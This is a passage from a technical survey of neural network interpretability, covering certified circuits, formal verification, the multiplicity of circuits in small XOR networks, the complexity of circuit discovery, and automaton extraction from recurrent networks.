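- Quasi-minimal: there is at least one component whose removal breaks the circuit.
- Locally minimal: removing any single component breaks it.
- Subset-minimal: removing any group of components breaks it.
- Cardinally minimal: no circuit with fewer components meets the condition.

A circuit can be locally minimal and still contain many unnecessary components. Suppose a network computes x, for inputs between 0 and 1, as ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + x. Removing any one of the three terms changes the output, so a search that removes one at a time keeps them all. Removing both ReLU terms together would leave the output unchanged.

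A single pass produces a subset-minimal circuit if adding components to a valid circuit never makes it invalid. Hadad and colleagues prove that circuits have this property when they must meet both types of robustness, the region used for patching contains the input region, and activations from different images can occur together. The last condition is hard to meet because a network's later activations depend on its earlier ones.

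Finding the smallest circuit takes more work. If adding components to a valid circuit never makes it invalid, researchers can look for "blocking sets", groups of components whose removal from the full network breaks it. Every valid circuit must contain at least one member of each blocking set, which gives a lower limit on its size. Searching for blocking sets of up to three neurons in the digit network took thousands of verifier calls for each image. In some cases, the circuit found by the single pass was already at the lower limit, so no smaller circuit exists, although there may be others of the same size.

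### What the certificates cover

The experiments used four networks. The digit network has layers of 13, 11 and 10 neurons, 34 in total, although the paper also gives the total as 31. The other three are convolutional networks. One classifies everyday photographs, one classifies traffic signs, and one predicts a control value for a taxiing aircraft from pictures of a runway. In these three, the researchers removed whole filters, each of which detects one small pattern across the image.

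Each circuit covers only three images and their neighbourhoods. The researchers used the verifier to find at least 100 circuits per network, and found the same number with a sampling method that checked the tolerance only on the images themselves. They then used the verifier to test whether the circuits found by sampling stayed within the tolerance throughout the neighbourhoods. The table gives averages for input robustness.

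| Images | Components | ε | Sampled circuit | Share that held | Certified circuit | Time to certify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 34 neurons | 0.01 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Photographs | 72 filters | 0.015 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 0.001 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Runways | 8 filters | 0.005 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

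All the certified circuits agreed with the full network throughout the input region, as their construction guarantees. Sampling took less than half a second on average. The percentages leave out the 1% to 5% of cases that the verifier couldn't decide in time.

The results show that a circuit that passes on a few images often fails on similar ones, but the failures may be slight. The sampling method keeps removing components as long as the circuit stays within the tolerance. If the tolerance is 2 and the circuit is off by 1.99, a tiny change to the image can push it over the limit. A slightly stricter tolerance, or a quick search for nearby images on which the circuit fails, might have improved the sampled circuits with little extra work.

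For patching robustness, the researchers compared certified circuits with circuits found by setting the other components to zero or to their average values. Between 33% and 63% of the uncertified circuits were robust, depending on the network and the method. In the digit network, the certified circuits were also smaller, with an average of 17.0 neurons compared with 20.0 for the circuits found using zeros. In the photograph network, the certified circuits kept an average of 65.6 of the 72 filters and took 90 minutes to find, and the verifier ran out of time on 31% of the comparison cases.

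For the three classifiers, the certificates for both types of robustness cover only the score of the correct class. A circuit can keep that score within the tolerance and still give another class a higher score, because its other scores are unrestricted. When Hadad and colleagues required all ten digit scores to stay within 4 of the network's, the average size of the input-robust circuits grew from 15.8 to 28.1 neurons.

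The regions are also very small. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a change of 0.01 is about two and a half of the 255 steps between black and white. Moving a digit one pixel sideways would normally take it outside the region. For traffic signs, the allowed change is only a quarter of a step. The certificate then covers infinitely many points around an ordinary stored image, but the only one a camera with 256 brightness levels could produce is the image itself.

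Certified circuits keep more neurons as the region grows. At ε = 0.05, those in the digit network kept 28.8 of the 34 neurons on average, and none of the sampled circuits agreed with the network throughout the region. A proof for a larger region would be more useful, but a circuit that contains almost the whole network does little to explain it.

Comparing the two kinds of circuit gives some clues about the mechanism. At ε = 0.01, certified circuits in the digit network had on average about four neurons that the sampled ones lacked, and were missing fewer than one of the sampled circuits' neurons. The extra neurons may help keep the circuit's output close to the network's when the image changes. For one picture of a bird, the certified circuit kept an additional filter that responded strongly to the lower part of the image, where most of an adversarial change occurred. Hadad and colleagues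 offer this only as an illustration. The certificate proves that certain filters are sufficient near three images, but it doesn't show what those filters compute or whether they do the same thing for other images.

*Certified Circuits* (2026) addresses a different weakness, that a circuit may depend on which examples the researcher happened to use. The method repeats the search on versions of the data set with random examples deleted, and leaves a component undecided when its results vary too much. It guarantees that a limited number of changes to the data set won't change the circuit. This guarantee concerns the search for the circuit, so it doesn't prove that the circuit and the network agree on the images between the examples.

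### Letting the proof choose the region

Hadad and colleagues have to choose a region before they can certify anything. In *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (2025), Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues instead start with one input and use the proof of its classification to find a region around it. A space explanation is a formula, and the network is guaranteed to give the same class to every input that satisfies it.

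Their method uses Craig interpolation, a technique from logic. It starts with two statements that contradict each other, in this case:

- A: the input is this particular sample.
- B: the network gives the input a different class.

The technique uses a proof of the contradiction to derive a third statement, the interpolant, which follows from A, contradicts B and uses only variables that A and B share. Since the interpolant follows from A, the sample satisfies it. It also contradicts B, so no input that satisfies it can get a different class.

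Suppose the two-unit network labels an input "large" when y is greater than 1, and the sample is x = 3. The statements x = 3, x ≥ 2 and x > 1 are all valid interpolants, but x = 3 covers only the original point. Labbaf and colleagues found the same variation in practice. Their strictest algorithm kept every input feature at its original value, while the others loosened most or all of them.

One network, with 50 hidden units, predicts the risk of a heart attack from 13 medical features. A typical explanation took 0.04 seconds and contained 51 equations or inequalities. For one of the algorithms, removing unnecessary conditions cut the average number of conditions to 3.8 but took about 17 seconds. An inequality can involve several features, so it can express a trade-off, such as one between age and cholesterol, that separate ranges for each feature would miss.

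Readable explanations are harder to get for images. For a digit network with 784 inputs and 200 hidden units, most of the algorithms produced formulas with 209 conditions, and the algorithm that gives the loosest formulas produced over 67,000. Attempts to simplify these ran out of time. The running time also rose considerably with more layers, because the solver has no special methods for neural networks.

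Even a short formula describes only the network's outputs. In one heart-attack network example, Labbaf and colleagues found that the predicted risk was high for greater age and lower blood pressure, with all other features fixed. The proof applies to the network's predictions near one sample, not to real patients.

### How far verifiers scale

The 2017 ACAS Xu networks have about 13,000 parameters each and are still used as tests in the annual verification competition. The 2026 competition set 3,618 problems, and the largest network was an image classifier with 138 million parameters and about 150,000 inputs. Its inclusion doesn't mean that any tool can prove a property of it. The vision transformers in the image-classification tests had only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. Hadad and colleagues say that verifiers now routinely certify the robustness of moderately large convolutional networks,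 but still have major difficulties with transformers.

The number of parameters only roughly predicts how hard a network is to verify. In a tiny region of inputs, most ReLUs stay either on or off, so even a large network may be almost linear there. One 2026 test used image generators with up to 68 million parameters but varied only five of their inputs. Certifying a circuit is harder than checking a single property of the same network, because the verifier has to analyse the network and the circuit together and repeat the check for every component.

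A proof also depends on the verifier's code and arithmetic being correct. Katz and colleagues acknowledged that rounding errors could make Reluplex's results incorrect. Ladner and colleagues note that a counterexample very close to the limit can pass or fail depending on the software that runs the network. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a right one, but a false proof may go unnoticed unless another tool finds a counterexample.

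## The XOR function: listing every explanation of one small network

Hadad and colleagues could prove that a circuit matches a network near certain images, but such a proof does not show whether a quite different circuit matches it equally well. Finding out requires listing the circuits instead of the inputs, which Méloux and colleagues did for networks small enough to allow it.

The example network computes XOR ("exclusive or"), which takes two bits and returns 1 if exactly one of them is 1. It has two hidden layers of three units each. It gets all four possible inputs right, which can be proved by running it on each one. The network has 6 + 9 + 3 = 18 connections between its units, so there are 2^18 = 262,144 ways to choose which connections to keep and which to delete, few enough for a laptop to test them all.

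Researchers usually look for an explanation in one of two ways. In the first, which Méloux and colleagues call "where-then-what", they find a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then work out what it computes. In the second, "what-then-where", they propose an algorithm and then search the network for activations that correspond to its variables. Méloux and colleagues carried out both searches systematically and counted every explanation that passed the usual tests.

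### The tests, on a network of four units

A simpler, hand-built network is enough to show how the tests work. It has one hidden layer of four ReLU units (p, q, r and s) and outputs 1 when the total in the last column is greater than ½.

| a, b | p = ReLU(a − b) | q = ReLU(b − a) | r = ReLU(a + b) | s = ReLU(a + b − 1) | p + q + r − 2s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
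| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

If we keep only p, the circuit's output differs from the full network's on one of the four inputs, (0, 1), so its circuit error is 1/4. If we keep only p and q, the error is zero, and the circuit seems to compute "one bit but not the other, or the reverse". Keeping only r and s also gives zero error, but that circuit seems to compute "at least one bit, but not both". Of the 16 possible subsets of units, six have zero error: these two pairs and four larger sets that contain at least one of them.

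To interpret a circuit, we choose which activations of each unit count as 0 and which as 1, and assign each unit a logic gate. The mapping is consistent if, on every input, each gate gives the value we read from its unit. For the circuit with r and s, we can read r as 1 whenever it is positive, which makes it an OR gate, and read s as an AND gate. The output is then "r but not s". Reading r as 1 only when it reaches 2 doesn't work, because we would then read both units as 0 on the inputs (0, 0) and (0, 1), and no gate can give different outputs for the same two values.

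The circuit with r and s has eight consistent mappings, even if we allow only a single cutoff between 0 and 1 for each unit. We can swap the labels 0 and 1 on either or both units and change the output gate to compensate, which gives four versions. One combination of r and s never occurs, because both bits can't be 1 unless at least one of them is. The output gate can return either value for that combination, which doubles the number to eight. The circuit with p and q also has eight.

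In the third test, we run the network on one input, the base, but replace the activation of a chosen unit with its value on a second input, the source. We then make the same swap in the algorithm's variable and check whether the network and the algorithm give the same output. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of base and source pairs for which they do.

This test can distinguish interpretations that ordinary inputs can't. In the circuit with p and q, the output gate could be OR or XOR, because p and q are never both 1 on ordinary inputs. Suppose the base is 0, 1 and we give p the value it has on 1, 0. Both units are now 1, and the circuit outputs 1, which matches OR but not XOR. Over all 16 pairs of inputs, swapping p gives an accuracy of 100% for OR and 94% for XOR.

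The test can also reveal a backup. If p is set to 0 in the full network with the base 1, 0, an algorithm that relies on p and q predicts an output of 0, but the network still outputs 1 because r is still 1. The accuracy for p is 13 out of 16, or 81%.

### The counts

In the trained XOR network, Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits with zero error, and each had more than 500 consistent interpretations on average. The search in the other direction also found more than one algorithm with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, and the same algorithm could fit in several places. There were more than 150 perfect placements that used no unnecessary units. Some of these can arise when a unit in the second layer merely copies one in the first, because a variable located at either unit may then pass the test.

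The counts of algorithms and placements are lower bounds. There are infinitely many ways to write XOR as a formula, and a search can test only finitely many of them. A variable might also correspond to a combination of activations that the search didn't include.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes in describing these experiments that the numbers grow dramatically with network size. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* followed up by training small networks on Boolean tasks under different conditions. Wider hidden layers led to significantly more equivalent circuits. Training methods that encourage sparse networks, with few active connections, were only weakly associated with uniqueness.

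The same study found that networks trained on simpler tasks settled on one causal pathway, with a growing number of redundant circuits around it. Many circuits can therefore share one mechanism. In the four-unit network, for example, the circuits {p, q} and {p, q, s} are counted separately, although adding s never changes the output.

### Does it matter that there are so many?

On a pessimistic reading, the standard behavioural and causal tests don't single out a mechanism. A researcher who stops after finding one perfect circuit may have missed 84 others that do just as well. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, put the general point as "Validation is not identification". None of the ten interpretability papers they audited had a section on the assumptions needed to get from a good test score to a causal claim. A second audit, in which two people reviewed 30 papers, also found no such section,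 although some of its other counts depended on how the auditors applied their rules.

I would not treat all 85 circuits, or all of the hundreds of interpretations, as competing explanations. Swapping the labels 0 and 1 changes the names of the gates but not the computation. Other differences reflect something true about the network. For example, p and q are enough to compute XOR, and so are r and s. It would be wrong to say that either pair alone is how the network computes XOR, because the full explanation has to mention both. Explanations are harder to reconcile when they make incompatible claims about what the same activations represent, and a raw count doesn't show how often this happens.

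XOR is also an unusually weak test. It has only four possible inputs, each with a yes-or-no answer, so circuits can produce at most 16 different truth tables, and many thousands of the 262,144 candidates must share a table. It is therefore unsurprising that more than one circuit computes XOR. A task with more inputs would eliminate many of the 85 circuits.

Larger tasks need larger networks, which contain far more candidate circuits. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, a network contains several circuits that overlap very little and all reproduce the same behaviour. The number of subsets of connections grows so fast that some very different subsets must add up to almost the same result. If the network's decision has some margin for error, the small difference between them doesn't affect the answer. In the four-unit network, for example, p + q equals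 r − 2s on every input.

### Evidence from language models

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, listed all 4,096 subsets of 12 selected neurons. Yavuz was responding to a demonstration by the company Goodfire, in which removing 18 neurons from a language model changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz wanted to know how many of the neurons in such a group are necessary.

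The main experiment tested three small models on two-step questions, such as going from the Eiffel Tower to France and then to its capital. Yavuz copied the activations of 12 neurons from a run on the first step alone. This made the models rank the intermediate answer ("France") above the final one ("Paris") in 28 of 32 cases, while copying 12 random neurons never did. Often only a few of the 12 were needed. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that worked had four, seven or eight neurons, depending on the model.

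In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the preferred answer. These included 13 of the 15 cases where the model had only a small preference for the right answer, but only 4 of the 13 where its preference was stronger. Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the results, so the pattern needs confirmation. The experiment also tested only whether groups of neurons can change an answer, which is a weaker property than reproducing the behaviour, as a circuit does. Part of the effect was general disruption, because activations copied from an unrelated question also weakened the right answer considerably.

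Two papers disagree about whether alternative circuits in language models differ in ways that matter. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* varied the input statistics while keeping the task the same, in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, and found circuits that had different structures but were functionally interchangeable. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) made a similar measurement on its own circuits and found that they were not interchangeable. Which circuit a researcher reports hardly matters if the first result is typical, but if the second is, two careful teams could submit different explanations of the same model as evidence, and the choice between them would have consequences.

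### Stricter criteria

If the tests were too loose, one could tighten them by preferring the smallest circuit, but the two pairs in the four-unit network would still tie. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a later paper from Méloux's group, gives an example in which a symmetry of the network exchanges the two minimal explanations. They are equally simple, so no preference for simplicity can decide between them.

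Causal tests can also be too loose, because their strength depends on how freely one can match activations to variables. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) shows that almost any network can be aligned with any algorithm if the mapping between them can be arbitrarily complex. The complex mapping then performs the computation that the network was supposed to perform. The paper orders versions of causal abstraction by how much they restrict the mapping and the interventions, and a network that passes a stricter version also passes the looser ones.

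The choice of replacement values also affects which neurons look important. In another of Yavuz's experiments, setting 12 neurons to zero reduced a model's preference for the right capital city by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. That difference would usually count as evidence that the 12 neurons were important for the question. Replacing their values with those from questions about other capitals changed almost nothing, because their activations were nearly the same for every question. There was therefore no evidence that they carried information about any particular city.

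The blogger unruly abstractions tried a combination of tests on an even smaller XOR network, with two hidden layers of two units. In *comparing across possible worlds*, the circuit and the rest of the network exchange activations between runs on different inputs. Two of the four scores measure whether the circuit's activations are sufficient to restore the right answer and whether they are necessary to keep it. The other two, completeness and independence, measure whether the answer depends on anything outside the circuit.

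Several circuits had perfect scores for sufficiency and necessity, but only one set of units had the top scores for completeness and independence. The stricter tests therefore reduced the ambiguity but didn't remove it, because different choices of connections between those units all got the same scores. In the four-unit network, p and q would correctly fail the completeness test as the whole explanation, since r and s can produce the answer without them.

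Joshi and colleagues suggest asking when different interpretability methods should arrive at equivalent results. This question is easier to answer than whether any of them has found the true explanation.

### Living with several explanations

Méloux and colleagues also consider whether an explanation needs to be unique. For someone who wants to predict or control a network, any explanation that reliably allows this may be good enough. They think the lack of a unique explanation is a more serious problem for someone who wants to understand the network, and they point to a framework by Vilas and colleagues in which several kinds of evidence would together support an explanation.

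Another option is to make a narrower claim. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) reports that two trained transformers compute an XOR of three neighbouring bits. Citing Méloux and colleagues, it does not claim to have found the only circuit, so its claim would still hold if another were found.

Some networks have several explanations that differ harmlessly, because they only describe the network in different amounts of detail. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* argues that this kind of multiplicity is unavoidable. Any two networks with the same outputs share a trivial description that has only an input and an output. If descriptions counted as equivalent whenever they had a common summary, regardless of their level of detail, all explanations of those networks would be equivalent. In the XOR network, however, the several placements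 of one algorithm can disagree about where a variable is, even at the same level of detail.

### How hard the search becomes

Widening the XOR network's hidden layers from three neurons to six would increase its connections from 18 to 54. At a billion circuits per second, testing all 2^54 subsets on just one input would take nearly seven months. A cleverer method might avoid most of that work, so *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) examines how hard the underlying problems are for any method. It covers feedforward networks and distinguishes circuits that must work on a known, finite set of inputs from those that must work on every possible input.

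| Problem | Known inputs | Every possible input |
|---|---|---|
| Find a circuit, up to a given size, that reproduces the output | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Find a small set of units whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Find a small set of units that controls the output when patched | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Find a small set of units that overlaps every sufficient circuit | NP-hard | NP-hard |
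| Count the circuits that reproduce the output | #P-complete | #P-hard |
| Find a quasi-minimal circuit | Fast | Unknown |

No known method solves the NP-complete problems quickly in every case, but checking a proposed circuit is quick. Existing logic solvers can also handle these problems in translated form, and often do well in practice. The Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem is harder because even checking a proposed circuit involves searching through all the inputs. XOR avoids this difficulty because its four known inputs are its only possible inputs.

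Finding a circuit that reproduces the output is hard in general, even for networks with few layers. No efficient method is guaranteed to find a circuit close to the smallest possible size, unless widely held beliefs about computation are wrong.

The results for counting bear on whether a circuit is unique. Méloux and colleagues could count 85 perfect circuits in their network because they could try every possible circuit. In a large network, a researcher who has found one perfect circuit has no efficient general way to learn how many others there are. Finding a set of units whose removal would break all of them is also hard. In the four-unit network, removing both p and r is certain to break the behaviour because every perfect circuit contains at least one of them, but knowing this requires the list of circuits or an equivalent argument.

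Quasi-minimal circuits, which need only one unit whose removal breaks them, are the main exception. An algorithm can find one for a given input by starting with the whole network and removing units one at a time. If the answer is wrong after every unit is removed, it must have changed at some step, and the circuit just before that step is quasi-minimal. Adolfi and colleagues point out that a popular automated method also removes one component at a time. They think this explains why such methods find circuits that are useful but contain surplus parts and fail on other inputs.

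These are all worst-case results, and trained networks might have a structure that makes the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but think the experimental evidence so far is against it. They also show that some exhaustive checks remain practical when the search set is small. For example, we can test whether a network's answer stays the same when any few units are removed from a chosen group. The computing time grows steeply only with the size of the group. A group of 12 units has 4,096 subsets, as in Yavuz's experiments, and a group of 40 has about a trillion.

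## Small formal languages: finite automata extracted from recurrent networks

Nobody can list every input to a network that reads strings of any length, but a finite automaton with a few states can specify an output for each one. Since around 1990, researchers have therefore tried to extract such automata from trained recurrent networks.

A formal language is a set of strings. A network or automaton recognises a language if it accepts every string in the set and rejects all others. A language is regular if some finite automaton recognises it. The standard test cases are seven regular languages that Masaru Tomita published in 1982.

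| Language | Strings it contains |
|---|---|
| 1 | Only 1s |
| 2 | 10 repeated any number of times |
| 3 | No odd run of 1s followed later by an odd run of 0s |
| 4 | No 000 anywhere |
| 5 | An even number of 0s and an even number of 1s |
| 6 | The number of 0s minus the number of 1s is a multiple of 3 |
| 7 | A block of 0s, then 1s, then 0s, then 1s, any of which may be empty |

The running example here is Tomita 6, the set of binary strings in which the number of 0s minus the number of 1s is divisible by 3. The automaton needs three states, one for each remainder when this difference is divided by 3. Each 0 moves it up one state and each 1 moves it down one, wrapping round at the ends. It accepts a string if it finishes at remainder 0.

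### A network that is nearly right

An invented network with two hidden units shows how the extraction methods work and how they can fail. Its hidden vector (x, y) is a point on the unit circle that starts at (1, 0), or 0°. Each 0 in the input rotates the point counterclockwise by 119°, and each 1 rotates it clockwise by 119°. The network accepts a string if x is greater than ½ at the end, which means that the point is less than 60° from where it started.

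This network would classify every string correctly if its turns were 120°. With turns of 119°, the hand is off by one degree for each unit of the string's balance. The network still classifies all of the more than 10^18 strings of up to 59 symbols correctly. But it rejects a string of 63 zeros, which belongs to the language, and misclassifies about 4% of random 1,000-symbol strings.

### Dividing up the hidden vectors

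Lee Giles, Christian Omlin and colleagues developed the earliest of the three methods in the 1990s. Watrous and Kuhn, in *Induction of Finite-State Automata Using Second-Order Recurrent Networks*, also extracted automata from networks trained on simple languages at about that time. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, describe the version that Omlin and Giles published in 1996:

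1. Divide each unit's range into equal intervals, which divides the space of hidden vectors into cells.
2. Make the cell that contains the initial hidden vector the starting state.
3. Run the network for one step from that vector with each possible symbol, and record which cell the new vector falls in.
4. Whenever a new cell turns up, make it a state, label it with the network's output there, and repeat step 3 from the vector that reached it.
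5. Stop when no new cells turn up, then merge any states that no continuation of the string can tell apart.

In the clock-hand network, cutting each unit's range at 0 gives four cells. The hand starts at 0°. An input of 0 moves it to 119° and an input of 1 moves it to 241°, both in new cells. From 119°, another 0 leads to 238°, which is in the same cell as 241°, and a 1 leads back to 0°. From 241°, a 0 leads back to 0° and a 1 leads to 122°, which is in the same cell as 119°. The method stops with three states and six transitions, which form the correct automaton for Tomita 6.

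If we cut only x, there are two cells, and 119° and 241° fall in the same one. The method explores that cell only from the first vector that reached it, 119°. From there, reading a 0 keeps the network in the cell, and reading a 1 returns it to the start. The resulting two-state automaton wrongly rejects the string 10, whose balance is 0. On long random strings, it agrees with the language only five times in nine.

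Cutting every unit avoids this mistake here, but it produces far too many cells in a larger network. Later researchers often used k-means clustering instead, which sorts a sample of hidden vectors into k groups by proximity. Each group becomes a state, and a majority vote among its vectors decides its label and transitions. But the researcher still has to choose k before knowing how many states the network distinguishes.

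### Queries and counterexamples

Weiss and colleagues avoided that choice by using L*, an algorithm Dana Angluin published in 1987. L* treats two strings as leading to the same state until it finds a continuation after which one is accepted and the other rejected. It uses membership queries, answered by running the network, to find out whether a particular string belongs to the language. It also uses equivalence queries to find out whether a proposed automaton is correct, and it needs a counterexample if the automaton is wrong.

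For Tomita 6, L* begins with the empty string, which the network accepts, and the strings 0 and 1, which it rejects. The rejected strings need a second state, so L* also queries 00 (rejected) and 01 (accepted). This gives a complete two-state automaton, the same wrong one that came from cutting only x.

The string 10 is a counterexample. The automaton treats the strings 0 and 1 as equivalent, but when a 0 is added to each, the network rejects 00 and accepts 10. L* therefore adds a column to its table that records whether the network accepts each string followed by a 0.

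| String so far | Nothing added | 0 added | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | Accept | Reject | Remainder 0 |
| 0 | Reject | Reject | Remainder 1 |
| 1 | Reject | Accept | Remainder 2 |
| 00 | Reject | Accept | Remainder 2 |
| 01 | Accept | Reject | Remainder 0 |
| 10 | Accept | Reject | Remainder 0 |
| 11 | Reject | Reject | Remainder 1 |

There are three different patterns, so the automaton has three states. The last four rows give the transitions out of remainders 1 and 2. L* has found the right automaton by running the network on 11 strings of at most three symbols.

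Weiss and colleagues answer equivalence queries by comparing the L* automaton with a second automaton, because comparing it directly with the network would mean checking infinitely many strings. They build the second automaton from cells of hidden vectors, as Omlin and Giles did, starting with a single cell, and explore both automata in parallel. A conflict arises when two strings reach the same cell but different states of the L* automaton. The program then finds a suffix that distinguishes those states, appends it to both strings, and runs the network on the results. If the L* automaton misclassifies either extended string, that string is the counterexample. Otherwise the cell is too coarse, and the program splits it.

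In the clock-hand network, the first conflict is between the empty string, at (1, 0), and the string 0, at (−0.48, 0.87). The program splits each unit's range halfway between these vectors, at x = 0.26 and y = 0.44. The string 1 now has its own cell, so the program explores from there too. Adding a 0 brings the hand back to the starting cell, which accepts, but the two-state automaton rejects 10. Running the network on 10 confirms the counterexample.

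In larger networks, the first split cuts up to ten units in this way, and later splits add one cell at a time. The large first split helps the program detect wrong automata. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples (Extended Version)*, left out both this split and a small random test of each proposed automaton. The program then usually accepted an automaton with about two states, which agreed with the network on only 54% to 75% of strings. In the clock-hand network, for example, if the first split had cut only x, the cells would have produced the same wrong automaton as L*, and the comparison would have found no disagreement.

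### Merging the branches of a tree

Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, extract automata without equivalence queries. They run the network on a fixed sample of strings and build a prefix tree, which has one state for each distinct prefix in the sample. The tree reproduces the network's outputs on the sample but can't accept any string outside it. They then merge pairs of states if the network gives both the same output and their hidden vectors point in almost the same direction.

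Suppose the sample for Tomita 6 contains 000 and 11. The tree has six states, one for each prefix (the empty string, 0, 00, 000, 1 and 11). In the clock-hand network, the hand's position after 000 is within 3° of its position after the empty string. The positions after 11 and 0 are equally close, as are those after 1 and 00. Merging these pairs leaves three states and creates loops, so the automaton can handle much longer strings. Adding 01 to the sample supplies the only missing transition, for a 1 at remainder 1.

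The extracted automaton depends on how similar two vectors must be for their states to be merged. For Tomita 2, a very loose threshold merged so many states that the automaton accepted only the empty string. A strict threshold left many redundant states, which a standard procedure could remove without changing which strings the automaton accepted.

Merrill and Tsilivis justify a strict threshold by noting that units in trained networks tend to be close to −1 or 1. If two vectors of 100 such units differ in one unit, their cosine similarity is 0.98. A threshold of 0.99, which they used in most of their experiments, therefore merges only vectors whose units all match.

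### How well the automata matched

Merrill and Tsilivis used 300 short strings to recover the exact automaton for Tomita 1 to 6 in all five runs. For Tomita 7, they recovered it in three of the five runs and averaged 99.6% agreement. K-means clustering also succeeded on the first six but reached only 57% on Tomita 7.

The Tomita languages are easy, so Weiss and colleagues also trained 180 networks on languages defined by randomly generated automata with five or ten states. The table shows averages for one demanding group, LSTMs (recurrent networks with a separate memory vector) trained on ten-state languages with three symbols. Each of these LSTMs had two layers of 500 units.

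| Method | Time | States found | Agreement with the network on strings of length 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L* with cells | 16 seconds | 10 | 100% |
| Equal intervals | 500 seconds (time limit) | 64,720 | No strings covered |
| K-means | 251 seconds | 12 | 89% |

The agreement figures come from random samples, and every network in this group had learned its language almost perfectly, which makes extraction much easier. By comparison, LSTMs with 50 units reached only 91% accuracy on the ten-state languages. Their extracted automata averaged 68 states and agreed with the LSTMs 88% of the time. When Weiss and colleagues tried harder languages that the networks learned less well, raising the time limit from 50 to 1,000 seconds improved agreement by only about five percentage points.

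How well extraction works also gives evidence about the network's internal states. Merrill and Tsilivis compared a network trained on Tomita 6 for two passes through the data with the same network after 20 passes. The network made no mistakes at either stage, but they needed far fewer strings to extract the right automaton from the later version. For most of the languages, the number of states left after merging also tended to fall with further training. Like the network that learned addition modulo 113, these networks kept changing internally while their measured performance stayed the same.

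### Errors in networks with perfect scores

Weiss and colleagues trained an LSTM to recognise simple email addresses. It made no mistakes on 40,000 training strings or 2,000 test strings. Within seconds, the search for counterexamples found that the LSTM accepted 25.net, 2hs.net and 5x.nem, none of which is an email address. Random sampling found no such strings in 400 seconds.

A perfect test score limits the error rate only for strings from the same source as the test strings, which here were valid addresses and altered versions of them. The result may have been quite accurate for such strings, but it didn't cover 25.net.

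The search found the errors but never produced a usable automaton. The last one it proposed had 134 states and did little better than chance on the training set. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton could represent what the network had learned.

They also trained networks to recognise strings of letters with balanced brackets. No finite automaton can do this for every string, because brackets can be nested to any depth and an automaton can track only a limited number of levels. Each successive automaton handled one more level of nesting, up to eight, whereas random sampling reached only two or three levels. The search then found an unbalanced string that one network accepted, although that network had made no mistakes on more than 44,000 training strings.

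### Which of the two does the automaton explain?

An extracted automaton is sometimes correct on strings that the network gets wrong. In Weiss and colleagues' first set of experiments, a network for Tomita 6 was 99.94% accurate on strings of up to 28 symbols. The automaton they extracted from it was exactly the three-state automaton for the language, so it classifies strings of every length correctly.

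They didn't report how this network did on longer strings, but the clock-hand network shows how the gap could grow. The automaton returns to an exact state after every symbol, while the hand carries its error forward. Networks don't have to drift this way. *First-Order Recurrent Neural Networks and Deterministic Finite State Automata* reports that networks trained only on short strings often classified every test string correctly, including some of length 1,000.

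When the automaton and the network disagree, the automaton can't be a complete account of the network's behaviour. The three-state automaton describes the language, but it describes the clock-hand network only while the balance stays below 60. An exact automaton for that network needs 360 states, because the hand can stop at any whole number of degrees. It would predict the rejection of 63 zeros, but it would hide the fact that the network counts remainders with a slight error. The small automaton with a note about the 1° error is a better explanation than either automaton alone.

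Exact agreement would reveal more here than it did for the addition networks. A recurrent network carries forward only its hidden vector, so two strings that lead to the same vector get the same outputs after any continuation. If an automaton with no redundant states agrees with the network on every string, each reachable hidden vector must therefore belong to exactly one of the automaton's states. The automaton still shows only which past inputs the network treats alike. For Tomita 6, it would be the same whether the network stored the remainder as an angle or used a separate unit for each remainder.

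### Kolen's objection

Kolen's *Fool's Gold* argued in the 1990s that extraction methods can return finite automata that aren't really in the network. The argument starts from automata theory, where two situations count as the same state only if they lead to the same outputs for all possible future inputs. Clustering instead tests whether two hidden vectors are close together.

Kolen describes a network with three hidden units that receives no input. It outputs A when the first unit is below zero and B otherwise. Kolen started it from 1,000 hidden vectors, all within 0.01 of a common centre. After one step they were still close together and all gave the same output. By the seventh step some gave A and others B, and after 50 steps they had spread over the whole region in which the network operates.

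This is chaotic behaviour, in which small differences grow exponentially. Any cell, however small, will eventually contain vectors that go on to give different outputs. The extracted machine's transitions then appear random, although the network is deterministic. Kolen adds that distinguishing a random machine with few states from a deterministic one with many is very difficult, and probably infeasible.

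The second half of the objection is about the observer. An observer watches a white dot on a spinning bicycle wheel and, at regular intervals, writes down r if the dot is on the right and l if it is on the left. The record consists of runs of r followed by runs of l, such as rrrlll or rrrllll, and the lengths of the two runs never differ by more than one. Records from wheels turning at many different speeds form a language that no finite automaton can recognise, because matching the two runs means remembering a number that can be arbitrarily large. It is a context-free language, the next class up from the regular languages.

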